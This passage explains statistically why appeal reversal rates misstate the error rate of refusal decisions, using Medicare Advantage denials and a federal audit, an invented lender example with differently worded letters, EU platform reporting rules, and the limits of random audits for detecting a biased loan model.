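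Patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of all refusals. Out of 1,000 refusals, then, there were about ten appeals, and seven or eight of them succeeded. The appeals provide no information about the other 990. Write a for the share of refusals that people appeal, e₁ for the share of those that are wrong, and e₀ for the share of the rest that are wrong. The overall error rate is

e = a·e₁ + (1 − a)·e₀.

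If people appealed 1% of refusals and 75% of the appealed refusals were wrong, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 0.75%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 99.75%, if they were all wrong.

The inspector general's office later reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals to authorise treatment, whether or not anyone had appealed them. The refusals came from 15 large insurers during one week in June 2019. In a 2022 report, the office concluded that 13% of such refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them.

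These percentages come from different years and partly different kinds of refusal, so they can't be combined exactly. If they did describe the same 1,000 refusals, 130 would have been wrong, and seven or eight of those 130 patients would have won an appeal. Only two or three of the 870 patients whom insurers rightly refused would have appealed. Wrongly refused patients would have been about 20 times as likely to appeal as the others. That is plausible, since a doctor who is sure that a patient qualifies has the best reason to spend time on the paperwork.

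The outcome of an appeal doesn't always show whether the original decision was right. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient sent in a test result it had never seen, or because a small claim isn't worth contesting. A reviewer may also uphold a wrong decision by relying on the same faulty file.

The reversal rate can also change when the error rate does not. In these invented figures, a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and always decides appeals correctly:

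| Letter | Appeals from people wrongly refused | Appeals from people rightly refused | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 160 | 20% | 60 |
| Informative | 40 | 40 | 50% | 60 |
| Reassuring | 20 | 80 | 20% | 80 |

The informative letter persuades most people with hopeless cases not to appeal. The reversal rate rises to 50%, which a newspaper might report as a sign that the lender's decisions had become much worse. The reassuring letter makes everyone half as likely to appeal, in line with the Dublin finding that explanations lower the intention to appeal. The reversal rate stays the same, but 20 more people are left with a wrong refusal. If the lender reported only its reversal rate, it would look worse with the informative letter than with the reassuring one, even though the reassuring letter discouraged justified appeals.

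Appeals also come almost entirely from people who got a bad result. Someone whom a bank wrongly approves for a loan has little reason to complain, even if she later struggles with the debt. In the Uber case, if a driver inflated a fare and the system didn't detect it, the passenger could not appeal against the failure to suspend him. Reversal rates therefore provide almost no information about mistakes that favour the person the decision is about.

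The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how often they reverse decisions about users' posts after a complaint. They must separately publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. A platform can estimate an error rate by having people check a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed and those that left a post online.

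A random check is still limited by what the reviewers look for. The inspector general's reviewers compared each request with Medicare's rules. If reviewers compared the religion-sensitive loan model's refusals with the bank's rules, they would find that every Muslim it refused had debts above the official 40% limit, and they would approve all of those refusals. They would discover the unequal treatment only if the sample also included loans the bank had granted, because some of those would have gone to non-Muslims with debts above the limit.
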